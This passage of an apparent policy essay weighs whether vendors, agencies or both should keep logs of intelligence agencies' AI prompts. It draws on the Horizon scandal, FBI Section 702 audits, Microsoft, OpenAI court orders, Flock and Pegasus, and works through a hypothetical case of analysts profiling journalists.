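The contract limited these queries. A Fujitsu procedure document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) sets a yearly limit and carries any query above it over to the next year. Each query could cover one branch for no more than 31 days, so a dispute about a whole year's accounts would require twelve. At one point, Post Office staff seem to have lost track of the terms. Alan Simpson, of its security team, wrote in an email that requests far exceeded the original agreement and asked for a copy of it.

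The charges are less clear. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, Fujitsu (2024) says the contracts in force from the end of 2002 to 2006 had no fee per query, only an annual charge that would rise if the Post Office wanted a higher limit. Evidence in the later civil litigation indicated a fee of hundreds of pounds for each query above the limit, but the parties could not agree on the figures.

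Whether the price kept evidence from defendants is disputed too. David Posnett, a Post Office manager who handled the queries, told the inquiry that the Post Office did not seek some data partly because of the cost. Another investigator said the limit "just slowed you down a bit". Fujitsu points out that the Post Office had agreed to the limits, could have renegotiated them, and seldom tried. Fujitsu has an interest in arguing this, but its argument is supported by evidence that several investigators did not know they could ask for the data.

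In eight of the cases the inquiry studied, the Post Office apparently never obtained the audit data, so the defendants could not have received it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, got some audit data, but late. In February 2010, the month before her trial was due, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins complained that "nobody has bothered to ask us for any logs". Her lawyers received data a month later, but only for December 2006 to December 2007. She went to prison that year, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

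The High Court considered the audit data in 2019, in a case brought against the Post Office by about 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. In his judgment on Horizon's reliability, republished by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Mr Justice Fraser called the audit data the best evidence of what had happened in a branch. He held that the Post Office should have consulted it in every dispute with a subpostmaster, and that Fujitsu's charges for the data did not excuse the failure. The Post Office had instead relied on its own management reports, which he found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. In Lepton in 2012, for example, the reports showed that a subpostmaster had reversed a £76.09 bill payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant. Jenkins checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right.

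So far, the case somewhat favours keeping a log with the vendor. Fujitsu's record was better than the customer's, and in Misra's case Fujitsu's staff urged the Post Office to look at it. The failure was in releasing the log, which only the prosecution could request.

But Fujitsu had also made the faulty system. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal set out Fraser's finding that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A transaction added this way would look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The court also quoted a note that Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed in 2010, about a bug then affecting some 40 branches. The risks listed in the note included the effect on ongoing legal cases and the "ammunition" that branches would gain. Fraser concluded that both companies were sensitive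 about keeping the bug to themselves.

Ordinary storage problems also led to the loss of audit data. Until January 2004, Fujitsu kept this data for only 18 months, and after that for seven years. By the time deletions were suspended in 2014, all data from before about June 2007 was gone. This included the archived data from the branch of Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office had sued over a shortfall in early 2004, although Fujitsu later found a disc with three weeks of it. Tapes covering six days in August 2000 also failed at both data centres, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu recovered all but one day from other archives. Patterson could not confirm that the extracts were ever enough, on their own, for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working properly. An AI vendor that hands over prompts without the system prompt, retrieved documents and model version would leave a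 court in a similar position.

According to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, the first volume of the public inquiry's report, from July 2025, found that the Post Office's managers ought to have realised that Horizon had faults. They still prosecuted subpostmasters on the "fiction" that the system's figures could always be trusted. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026), the inquiry's chair, wrote that the other five volumes were still some months from completion in July 2026. Fujitsu has meanwhile changed its practice, and a later version of its *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* makes the Post Office state whether it wants the data for an investigation or action against a postmaster.

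### What Microsoft could learn without reading

A vendor can hold a customer's data and still be unable, or unwilling, to read it. In August 2025, the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it commissioned a second review.

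On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, which showed that the ministry was using AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands.

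Usage totals can be enough for a vendor to act on if somebody else has already explained what they mean. A storage bill doesn't show whose calls are in the files. People inside had told the journalists that, and without their report Microsoft would probably have gone on believing its May findings. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, weeks before Microsoft cut the services off. An inquiry could not learn from Microsoft's accounts which Palestinians were recorded or what became of them.

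### Logs sold as an extra

In another case involving Microsoft, the customer noticed an intrusion that the vendor had missed. In May 2023, hackers whom US officials link to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. They had stolen a Microsoft signing key that let them forge the credentials needed to open an account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major breaches for the US government, investigated the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) puts the victims at 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

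The State Department's security team raised the alarm on June 15. The department had bought one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, which included a log of each time someone opened a message, and the team had written a rule to flag unusual entries. Customers on cheaper licences did not have that log, so they could not have run the same check. As with Horizon, the vendor could record the crucial facts, but access to them depended on the customer's budget. After criticism, Microsoft agreed that July to give more customers these logs at no extra charge, and the Board recommended that cloud providers include such logging by default.

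A vendor that holds the logs also decides how long to keep evidence of its own mistakes. Microsoft's records of its own systems were worse than the log it had sold. It could not establish how the hackers had got the key, and said it no longer had the relevant logs because of its retention policies. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, involving data from a crashed system. The Board found that Microsoft came to doubt this explanation within months but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

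### Court orders for OpenAI's logs

Courts can make a vendor keep logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for their articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. The order applied to consumer accounts and to most developers. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge upheld it in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

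In November 2025, after the logs had been preserved, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge, Sidney Stein, affirmed that decision in January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the court did not require the publishers to accept this. The publishers were better placed than the subpostmasters because they could demand the record directly from the company that held it.

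The case offers only limited help to an inquiry into a state agency. The preservation order excluded OpenAI's enterprise customers and those with zero data retention, and an intelligence service would almost certainly have terms of that kind. The order also applied only from May 2025 onwards, so it could not recover what OpenAI had already deleted.

Unlike a copyright defendant, a government can also intervene in a suit against a vendor to keep information secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had arranged flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. The government was not a defendant, but it intervened to claim that the case would expose state secrets, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. A government could similarly stop a vendor from handing over an agency's prompts, even if the vendor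 were willing.

### Objections to trusting the vendor

Security services' first objection is to having their secrets on a company's computers, and the threat reports support it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had been quietly forwarding some of its users' requests to Claude. One of those users was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a government database. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, forwarded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, uploaded by someone probably affiliated with the Chinese military. An American company therefore held both sets of data, and it then described them publicly. Theft is a further concern, because in the 2023 email theft one key stolen from a vendor opened the mail of many customers.

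The usual reply is that private firms already handle classified material. US contractors do so under security rules that cover the company, its buildings and its staff, and OpenAI says employees with security clearances are involved in its Pentagon work. A vendor could also put its reviewers inside a government facility, where they would read the log on a network with no outside connection. This would address most of the risk of theft from the vendor's own systems and keep the prompts away from the rest of the company.

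This arrangement also loses much of what made vendor custody attractive, because the agency would control the building, the network and, in many cases, the reviewers' clearances. If the reviewers flagged the files on the journalists, a supervisor could take away their access, and describing the files to a newspaper would be a crime. The arrangement probably works only if the contract names someone outside the chain of command to whom reviewers can report, and forbids the agency from removing them for doing so. US law already gives contractors' employees at intelligence agencies a way to take urgent concerns to an inspector general. An arrangement that relies on this should at least ensure that the reviewers know about it, and that a copy of what they saw is kept if they are removed.

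The vendor's own interests are a harder problem. A vendor whose model produced a false accusation has a reason to lose the evidence, and one with a large defence contract has a reason not to look for abuse. Horizon shows the first motive. Staff and the public also put pressure on vendors. Microsoft's employees had protested for months over its work for Israel before the company cut off the unit. But Microsoft acted after a newspaper had published the story, and it kept the rest of its business with the ministry. This pressure seems to work on abuses that are already public, where the log is least needed.

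It is better to limit the vendor's discretion by contract. The contract can fix the retention period, require an access log that covers the vendor's own engineers, and let a court or a defendant get entries from the vendor free of charge without going through the agency. If the agency also keeps a copy, an investigator can compare the two, and neither party could change the record unnoticed without the other's help. These measures preserve the evidence for others to examine, but they don't make an unwilling vendor look for abuse.

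Armed forces also fear that a company able to watch an operation will be tempted to interfere with it. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft switched off part of a foreign intelligence service's infrastructure, but it did so without reading any of the unit's content. It could do this because it ran the servers, and keeping the logs away from it would not have changed that. A ministry worried about a cut-off should negotiate the terms of suspension, for instance by requiring notice and time to move its work elsewhere. It could then let the vendor preserve and report what it sees but deny it the right to stop the service. The vendor might well refuse those terms, because it would have to keep supplying a customer it believed was breaking the law.

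### The journalists' files under vendor custody

Suppose the agency in CE-0209 reached the model through the vendor's cloud on commercial terms, with no zero data retention. On March 3 the classifier scores the first prompt at 0.81 and lets it through. More prompts follow over the next weeks, each about a different person. A summarising tool then shows that nearly all of these supposed espionage suspects work for newspapers, which no single prompt makes obvious. A reviewer asks the agency about this, and the agency answers, as expected, that the work is authorised. If the vendor had agreed to something like the GSA's draft clause, it might have breached its contract by looking at the prompts.

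Suppose also that the vendor does not pursue the matter but keeps the flagged entries under its usual policy. In November, the court orders it to produce them. Unless the government blocks the order, the court receives the flagged prompts, the model's profiles and the version of the model that wrote them. It can compare these with the agency's copy, and any difference would show that someone had changed one of them. The vendor will have deleted the unflagged prompts in the spring, so the court would not know how many other people the analysts had looked into. The court would still depend on the agency for the analysts' names, the supervisors' approvals and any proof of a real espionage case.

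All of this assumes somebody goes to court. The subpostmasters at least knew they were being accused. A journalist whose file is never used in court has no reason to ask for the log, and the vendor, bound by its contract and possibly by secrecy law, could not tell them it existed.

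## Logs held by the agency that uses the model

The simplest arrangement is for the agency to keep the whole log, because it already has the records of who typed the prompts, who approved them and whether there was a real case behind them. A court that gets its evidence from the vendor still has to ask the agency for this information. The agency's systems record each use of the model, and its compliance staff, or lawyers from a parent department, then check whether some of those uses had a lawful reason. They report their findings to a court or a legislature, which can order changes.

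### Why agencies want to keep their own logs

The main reason for the agency to hold the logs is secrecy. A counter-espionage unit's prompts are as sensitive as its case files, and the agency already has the vetted staff and closed networks that protect those files. An internal auditor can also read the prompts alongside the case file, unredacted, whereas a vendor's reviewer can only send the agency written questions.

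Internal staff can also act sooner, because they don't need a court order or contract clause to open the log. The agency can build checks into the software so that a search doesn't run until the user types a reason or names the lawyer who approved it. An outside custodian usually gets the entry after the search has run.

An agency that holds its own logs is also clearly responsible for them. If a judge finds a gap in the log, the judge can order the agency's director to explain it. Responsibility was less clear in the Post Office's Horizon cases, because Fujitsu held the audit data. When defendants did not receive that data, the Post Office could point to the fees Fujitsu charged for it, and Fujitsu could reply that the Post Office had seldom asked.

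These are good arguments if the agency's leaders want their staff to follow the rules. Some of the best public evidence on how the arrangement works comes from the FBI, because the Justice Department (DOJ) has audited the bureau's searches of one surveillance database for well over a decade.

### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives the communications of only about 3% of the targets, but its agents can search those communications for an American's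 name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

An agent who runs such a search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and choose terms that don't return much else. The FBI's log records the search term, the date, the agent and, for searches about Americans, a written reason. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the log and report violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and must approve the programme every year.

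According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the audits found little wrong until about 2016, when the number of improper searches began to climb. Many came from a feature that let an agent search for a long list of people at once for the same reason. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. It also found that the FBI, unlike the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not make its staff log why they were searching for an American, which made its searches harder to audit.

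The FBI began to require a written reason in 2019 but let agents pick one from a menu, and the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The court also came to doubt the FBI's record-keeping. The department had reported that the FBI ran no searches about Americans purely for evidence of a crime in three months, which the court said "strains credulity".

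The number of searches about Americans has since fallen by more than 99% from its peak. The figures below are for years that run from December to November, at least up to 2024.

| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Main changes that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | The Attorney General orders a new internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in to search Section 702 data; lawyers approve large batches; agents write reasons in their own words |
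| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Agents face escalating penalties for repeated violations; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval for every search about an American, and an audit of each one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 2021 total was unusually high, mainly because of one investigation into foreign hackers, but much of the drop after that year probably came from changing a default in the FBI's systems. Until mid-2021, those systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out, so agents ran many improper searches without knowing it. The new default largely stopped this after years of after-the-fact audits had failed to. The audits contributed by revealing the problem and giving the court grounds to press for reform.

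### What a sample can catch

Until April 2024 the National Security Division checked only a sample of the FBI's searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, describes the method in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Each year the Division's lawyers chose some of the FBI's field offices and usually looked at 90 days of searches in each. They gave priority to large offices, so they audited some smaller ones only every four years.

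Auditors who check a random sample of the log are more likely to find abuse when more of its entries are abusive. If they sample a fraction f of the entries and m entries are abusive, they have a 1 − f chance of missing each abusive entry and a chance of about (1 − f)^m of missing them all. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of log audited | 1 abusive entry | 10 abusive entries | 100 abusive entries |
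|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99% |

Auditors who read a small random sample of the log are likely to find frequent violations, such as agents misunderstanding a rule and breaking it every day, but they are likely to miss an official who looks up a few chosen people. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten abusive entries, they would have to read about 26% of the log.

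The formula assumes that the auditors draw from the whole log, but the division did not draw from all of it. If an office gets one 90-day review every four years, improper searches that an agent runs on a single day have about a 6% chance of falling inside the review, whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

Auditing is still sparse in other parts of the FBI's work. GAO (2026), the auditing arm of Congress, looked at the FBI's "assessments", inquiries that agents can open before they have the evidence for a full investigation. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules on assessments, and it told GAO that this probably misses some. The Justice Department audits a sample of the national-security assessments at each field office about once every four years.

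Even a large sample won't expose abuse if the abusive entries look legitimate. An auditor who draws the sample prompt from CE-0209 sees a case number and an approved request for counter-espionage work. The other prompts carry the same number and approval, so an auditor who accepts one will probably accept them all, even after reading the entire log. The auditor would have to check whether the espionage case contains any evidence, which would take the same small staff much longer than reading an entry.

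An auditor may also recognise the abuse but be unable to do much about it. The National Security Division is independent of the FBI, but the Attorney General is in charge of both. If the Attorney General ordered a search for someone, the division's lawyers would have to report their own boss to the court. Congress tried to keep politics out of the most sensitive searches by barring political appointees from approving them. But the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee, so Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025 without having been a career FBI employee, could approve them.

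### Auditing every search

The 2024 law required the Justice Department to review every search about an American within 180 days, instead of only a sample. Each week, the department's lawyers start reviewing the previous week's searches. The department's Office of the Inspector General examined the first year of results, from April 2024 to April 2025. Of about 9,089 searches, the department found that 127 had broken the rules. Of those 127, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, including 37 that were typing errors. In 18 cases, the agent did not have enough facts to justify the search. The office concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped.

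In one of the mistakes, an agent filled in an approval form for seven searches and marked them as concerning the news media, so the deputy director had to approve them. The FBI lawyer who handled the form didn't point this out, and the agent ran the searches without that approval and without labelling them as sensitive. The division caught the error, presumably because the form and the log didn't match. An AI log that links each prompt to its approval would allow the same comparison.

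The results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the FBI's own labels, because the full audit covers only searches that agents mark as being about Americans. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches, over 90% of which were about Americans but not marked as such. The labelling has improved much since then. The division found only two searches about Americans in a random sample of 498 marked as being about foreigners. That is good evidence against widespread mislabelling, but not against rare and deliberate abuse. If one search in 10,000 were a disguised search for an agent's enemy, a sample of 498 would include no such search about 95% of the time.

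The office relied on the division's decisions about individual searches instead of judging the searches itself, so its report cannot show whether the division was too lenient. It also could not examine the searches that senior officials had refused, because the FBI keeps no record of the requests it rejects. The previous deputy director, Paul Abbate, recalled turning down several sensitive requests. Similarly, if an agency logged only the prompts its model answered, an inquiry could not find out what else its staff had tried to do.

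Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that strict auditing was also making agents avoid searches they ought to run, and that they might miss a threat. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". None of the interviewed agents who run searches said the auditing had deterred them personally, and nobody has studied why the number of searches fell, so it is hard to know how serious the problem is.

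An agency that holds its own logs also sets the budget and rank of the people who check them. The FBI's internal audit office never had enough staff, and a government-wide hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped it from filling its vacancies. That spring the FBI moved the office into another division and abolished the post of the assistant director who had run it, though the office's staff said their duties had not changed.

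### The searches that left no record

Even a full audit can't find searches that were never logged. Since 2014, the FBI's main system for Section 702 data had included a "participants filter". After running a search, an agent could open a list of people who had been in contact with a surveillance target, pick one, and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, so the system did not require a reason or an approval and did not record when agents used the filter.

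The division's lawyers have no access to the system. They noticed the filter in August 2024, during a visit to a field office, and told the surveillance court. In early 2025 they concluded that each use of the filter was a new search, and the FBI switched it off. The FBI later brought back a version that records every use and requires the same approvals as any other search.

People still disagree about how much this mattered. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because in nearly all cases the filter could show only messages that the first search had already returned. They published this view without a board vote, as the board has lacked a quorum since President Trump removed its Democratic members. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, accuses the FBI of systematically violating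 the 2024 law. Its expert Goitein (2026) told Congress that it is still unknown how many of these searches took place or how many broke the rules. Demand Progress, a campaign group, complains that the government didn't even preserve an audit trail.

The board's staff are probably right about what the filter could show, but an agent's first search might have been for a foreign target, which requires no reason for reading any particular American's messages. Congress wanted agents to have a written reason and a lawyer's approval for picking one American from the list. No one can now check whether agents had good reasons. The division found no sign that they had used the filter for searches about journalists or politicians, but without records it had little to examine. The published total for 2024, the lowest in the table, also leaves out every use of the filter.

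An agency's AI software could easily have the same gap. It might log the prompt that retrieved a set of telephone records but not the follow-up questions an analyst asked about them. In CE-0209, an analyst could first ask for everyone in contact with a foreign embassy and mention the reporters only in the unlogged questions.

The dispute has since spread beyond the FBI. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to filter tools at agencies with access to the raw data, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cited the New York Times. *Wired* described the tools as letting analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, reasons or records that the law requires, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). The ruling is still secret. Senator Wyden (2026), who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses",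 and that the administration had refused a request from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders to release it by May 15. The government's 180-day period for reviewing such rulings for release ended on September 13. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the secrecy is itself illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the ruling on November 24.

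In this case, the audit system got its findings to a judge and to senators with security clearances, as its designers intended. But the executive branch controls when the public can read the findings, and Congress has had to debate the law while most voters know almost nothing about the violations.

### The law since April 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, to April 20, 2026. Congress then extended it by about ten days, which Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, credits to lawmakers from both parties who wanted a warrant requirement. Congress extended it again, by about six weeks, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

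The surveillance continues anyway, because the law allows it to run until the court's latest yearly approval expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on March 17, 2027. Companies still have to hand over the data until then, although McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared the companies would challenge this in court.

In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the incoming Democratic majority to reform the law otherwise. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include it in the bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want agents to get a court order before they search for an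 American. The outside check would then come before the search and depend much less on the FBI's log.

The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search about an American was also temporary, due to end by April 20, 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing all these searches even if the law no longer required it, partly because the FBI's auditors lacked the staff and expertise to take over.

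### How the NSA caught employees who spied on partners

The FBI's auditors mostly found carelessness. A September 2013 letter from the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, to Senator Chuck Grassley gives some idea of how well an agency's own log works against staff who knowingly break the rules. Ellard reported 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several had spied on spouses or lovers.

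In one case from 2005, a member of the military used his first day of access to the system to search for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. A review of the audit records found the searches four days later.

The NSA discovered other cases only because someone reported a suspicion or confessed. One civilian employee listened to foreign women's calls on nine telephone numbers between 1998 and 2003. The NSA found out when one of the women, a US government employee he was having an affair with, told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. Another employee admitted that she had put a foreign number from her husband's phone under surveillance because she thought he was unfaithful. Some others confessed during polygraph tests.

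The difference between four days and five years probably has a lot to do with how the entries looked. American email addresses stand out in a system for spying on foreigners, while foreign phone numbers are what NSA employees are supposed to enter. The letter also can't show how many people were never caught. Even in the cases the log did not expose, investigators could use it to look up what the employee had done once someone raised a suspicion. None of these employees had the support of the agency's leaders.

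### Records that disappeared

An agency that holds the only copy of a record can destroy it when senior officials want it gone. In 2002 the CIA videotaped its interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, at a secret site in Thailand. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, had staff destroy all 92 tapes. The public learned of this two years later. A special prosecutor investigated, and in 2010 the Justice Department announced that nobody would face charges for destroying the tapes.

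The tapes were incomplete even before they were destroyed. The CIA's inspector general reviewed them in 2003 and found 11 blank and two broken. The reviewers also compared them with written logs and cables and found a 21-hour gap that included two waterboarding sessions. They could find the gap only because the CIA had made a second record of the same events. After the destruction became public, Senate Intelligence Committee staff used the cables to reconstruct the interrogations, and that work grew into the committee's 2014 report on torture. The cables contained a great deal of information, but they were the interrogators' own account, and nobody could check them against the destroyed tapes.

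An agency can also prevent logs from being created. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, filed a whistleblower complaint about staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The board handles disputes between employers and unions, and its files contain witness statements and companies' confidential information. Berulis alleged that the board's IT staff were ordered to create powerful accounts for the DOGE team without keeping the usual records, that someone switched off monitoring tools, and that about ten gigabytes of data then appeared to leave the case-management system. The board denied that DOGE had access at that time and said its own investigation had found no breach.

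These remain allegations. The missing logs that Berulis described would make them hard to prove or disprove, which would harm even an innocent agency. If someone else had held a complete log, the board could have shown what happened.

### Licence-plate searches that outsiders could read

American police forces hold logs of another kind of search, and some have become public. The private company Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Police can search their own cameras and, if other forces agree to share, thousands of cameras across the country. Flock's system records who searched, when, and the reason they typed. The company stores the data on its servers, but each police force can export its log, and often has to release it to anyone who makes a public records request.

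In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used a log from the police in Danville, Illinois to show that local officers around the country had run more than 4,000 searches for immigration enforcement, many of them as favours to federal agents. The same month it reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and given as its reason that she "had an abortion". The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her.

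EFF later collected records of some 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that dozens of forces had used the cameras in connection with protests. Private citizens have also used the logs. In early 2026, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer with misconduct for repeatedly tracking a romantic partner. The case began after someone looked up a number plate on a website that compiles released Flock logs.

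Internal auditors had the same entries and had apparently missed these abuses or let them pass. Outsiders did better partly because there were so many of them, each with a reason to look for something different. They also benefited because the system spreads its records across departments. When an officer in Texas searches cameras in Illinois, the search appears in the log of the Illinois department, which has no particular reason to protect the officer. A department that wanted to hide its searches would have to persuade hundreds of others to withhold their logs.

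Public release has limits. Many officers enter only a word such as "investigation" as their reason, which is too vague for a reader to assess. The logs can also expose people the police were right to look for, or reveal an active case. An intelligence service could not publish its prompts this way, and public records laws generally exempt classified material. The service could publish totals, such as how many prompts concerned journalists and who approved them, as the US government does for FBI searches about Americans. Those totals would be reliable only if the agency labeled its prompts correctly.

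### The journalists' files under agency custody

Suppose the agency in CE-0209 keeps the only log and its parent ministry audits 2% of the entries each quarter. If the analysts used 150 prompts to build the files, the auditors have about a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them. They would see a real analyst, a case number and a supervisor's approval, and would probably mark the entry as compliant. The leaks came from the same ministry, so an auditor who became suspicious would have to tell a minister who badly wants to find the leaker.

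One of the FBI's rules would help here. Suppose the software made the analyst declare whether the subject was a journalist, and required approval from the head of the agency if the answer was yes. The analyst would then create evidence either way, because an honest answer would put a senior official's name on the files, while a false one would stay in the log, where anyone who later recognised the reporters' names could find it. But the agency's leaders would have to adopt this rule before March, and they could switch it off.

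In November the court asks for the log. An honest agency can give the judge a fuller answer than any vendor could, because it holds the analysts' names, the approvals, the prompts and the case file together. If the agency is dishonest, its lawyers can claim that the prompts are secret, or that staff deleted them as working material under the normal schedule. They could also hand over the log after an administrator has deleted the entries about journalists and removed the record of that deletion from the access log. The judge could compare the number of entries with the vendor's bill, and a shortfall would at least justify more questions, but the totals would match if the administrator had rewritten the entries instead of deleting them.

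## Logs kept by the agency that the supplier may inspect

One way to stop an agency from quietly rewriting its log is to let the vendor inspect it when someone suspects abuse. The log stays on the agency's premises and the vendor sees none of the ordinary work, but the agency's staff know that an outsider may read what they did. The public parts of the Pentagon's AI contracts give no vendor this right. Makers of commercial spyware have claimed this right for years, and their business is otherwise similar, since they are private firms selling powerful secret tools to states that run them on their own servers. The best-documented products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Graphite, from Paragon Solutions, also founded in Israel. Both infect a phone and copy what is on it, including messages from encrypted apps.

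### What NSO promises

NSO says that Pegasus keeps a tamper-proof log, and that customers must provide it when the company investigates a complaint. The Indian news site The Wire found this wording muddled. It could mean that the software prevents customers from altering the log, or only that customers have promised to hand over an unaltered copy. It was also unclear whether NSO could investigate a customer who refused to cooperate.

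NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) states that the company had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2024) counts six more that the company had suspended or terminated. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (2026) points out that the latest report, published in January 2026 while NSO was trying to enter the US market, omits how many customers NSO investigated or cut off.

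These figures are hard to compare with the abuse that outsiders have found. In 2021 a group of news organisations documented misuse of Pegasus in India, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Hungary and elsewhere, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. NSO's lawyers replied that the company had shut down customers' systems several times after confirming misuse (OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* reproduces the letter). But NSO does not name the customers it drops, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on these cases.

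An inspection can leave a complaint unresolved. When Human Rights Watch asked NSO about Pegasus attacks on Lama Fakih, a Human Rights Watch director, NSO answered that it had seen no evidence that its "existing" customers had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that the attacker could have been a former customer, or that NSO might have relied on incomplete information from a current one. If the first explanation is right, a vendor that cuts off an abusive customer can also lose access to the evidence.

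### The Israeli police inquiry

The most thorough known inspection of a spyware log took place in Israel. In January 2022 the business newspaper Calcalist reported that the police had been using Pegasus without court orders. The alleged targets included the heads of two ministries and organisers of protests against Benjamin Netanyahu's government, according to Lawfare's *Stay Calm and Proceed With Caution*. The attorney general appointed one of his deputies, Amit Merari, to lead a team with two retired division heads from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

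The final report by Merari, Dagan and Kats (2022), *דין וחשבון הצוות לבדיקת האזנות סתר לתקשורת בין מחשבים*, describes how the log worked in the police version of Pegasus, which ran on servers in police buildings. Officers worked through an ordinary interface, where they could delete records. Beneath it was an internal database, the audit log. Only NSO had the credentials to open the log, but NSO had to come to the police to read it.

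The team wrote the questions, and NSO's staff extracted the answers on police premises. For an interim report in February, the team searched for the phone numbers of the people Calcalist had named, including in records that officers had deleted from the interface. It found attempts to infect two of these people's phones, one of which succeeded. The police had court orders for both.

The team then extracted the records of every infection from 2016 to 2021, along with failed attempts where the data allowed. For each one it checked whether a court order was in force at the time and whether the order permitted this kind of interception. Every successful infection had a valid order, but four failed attempts lacked proper authority. In two of them the order covered only other kinds of wiretap, in one it had just expired, and in one the team could not find a required internal approval. The police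 said all four were honest mistakes.

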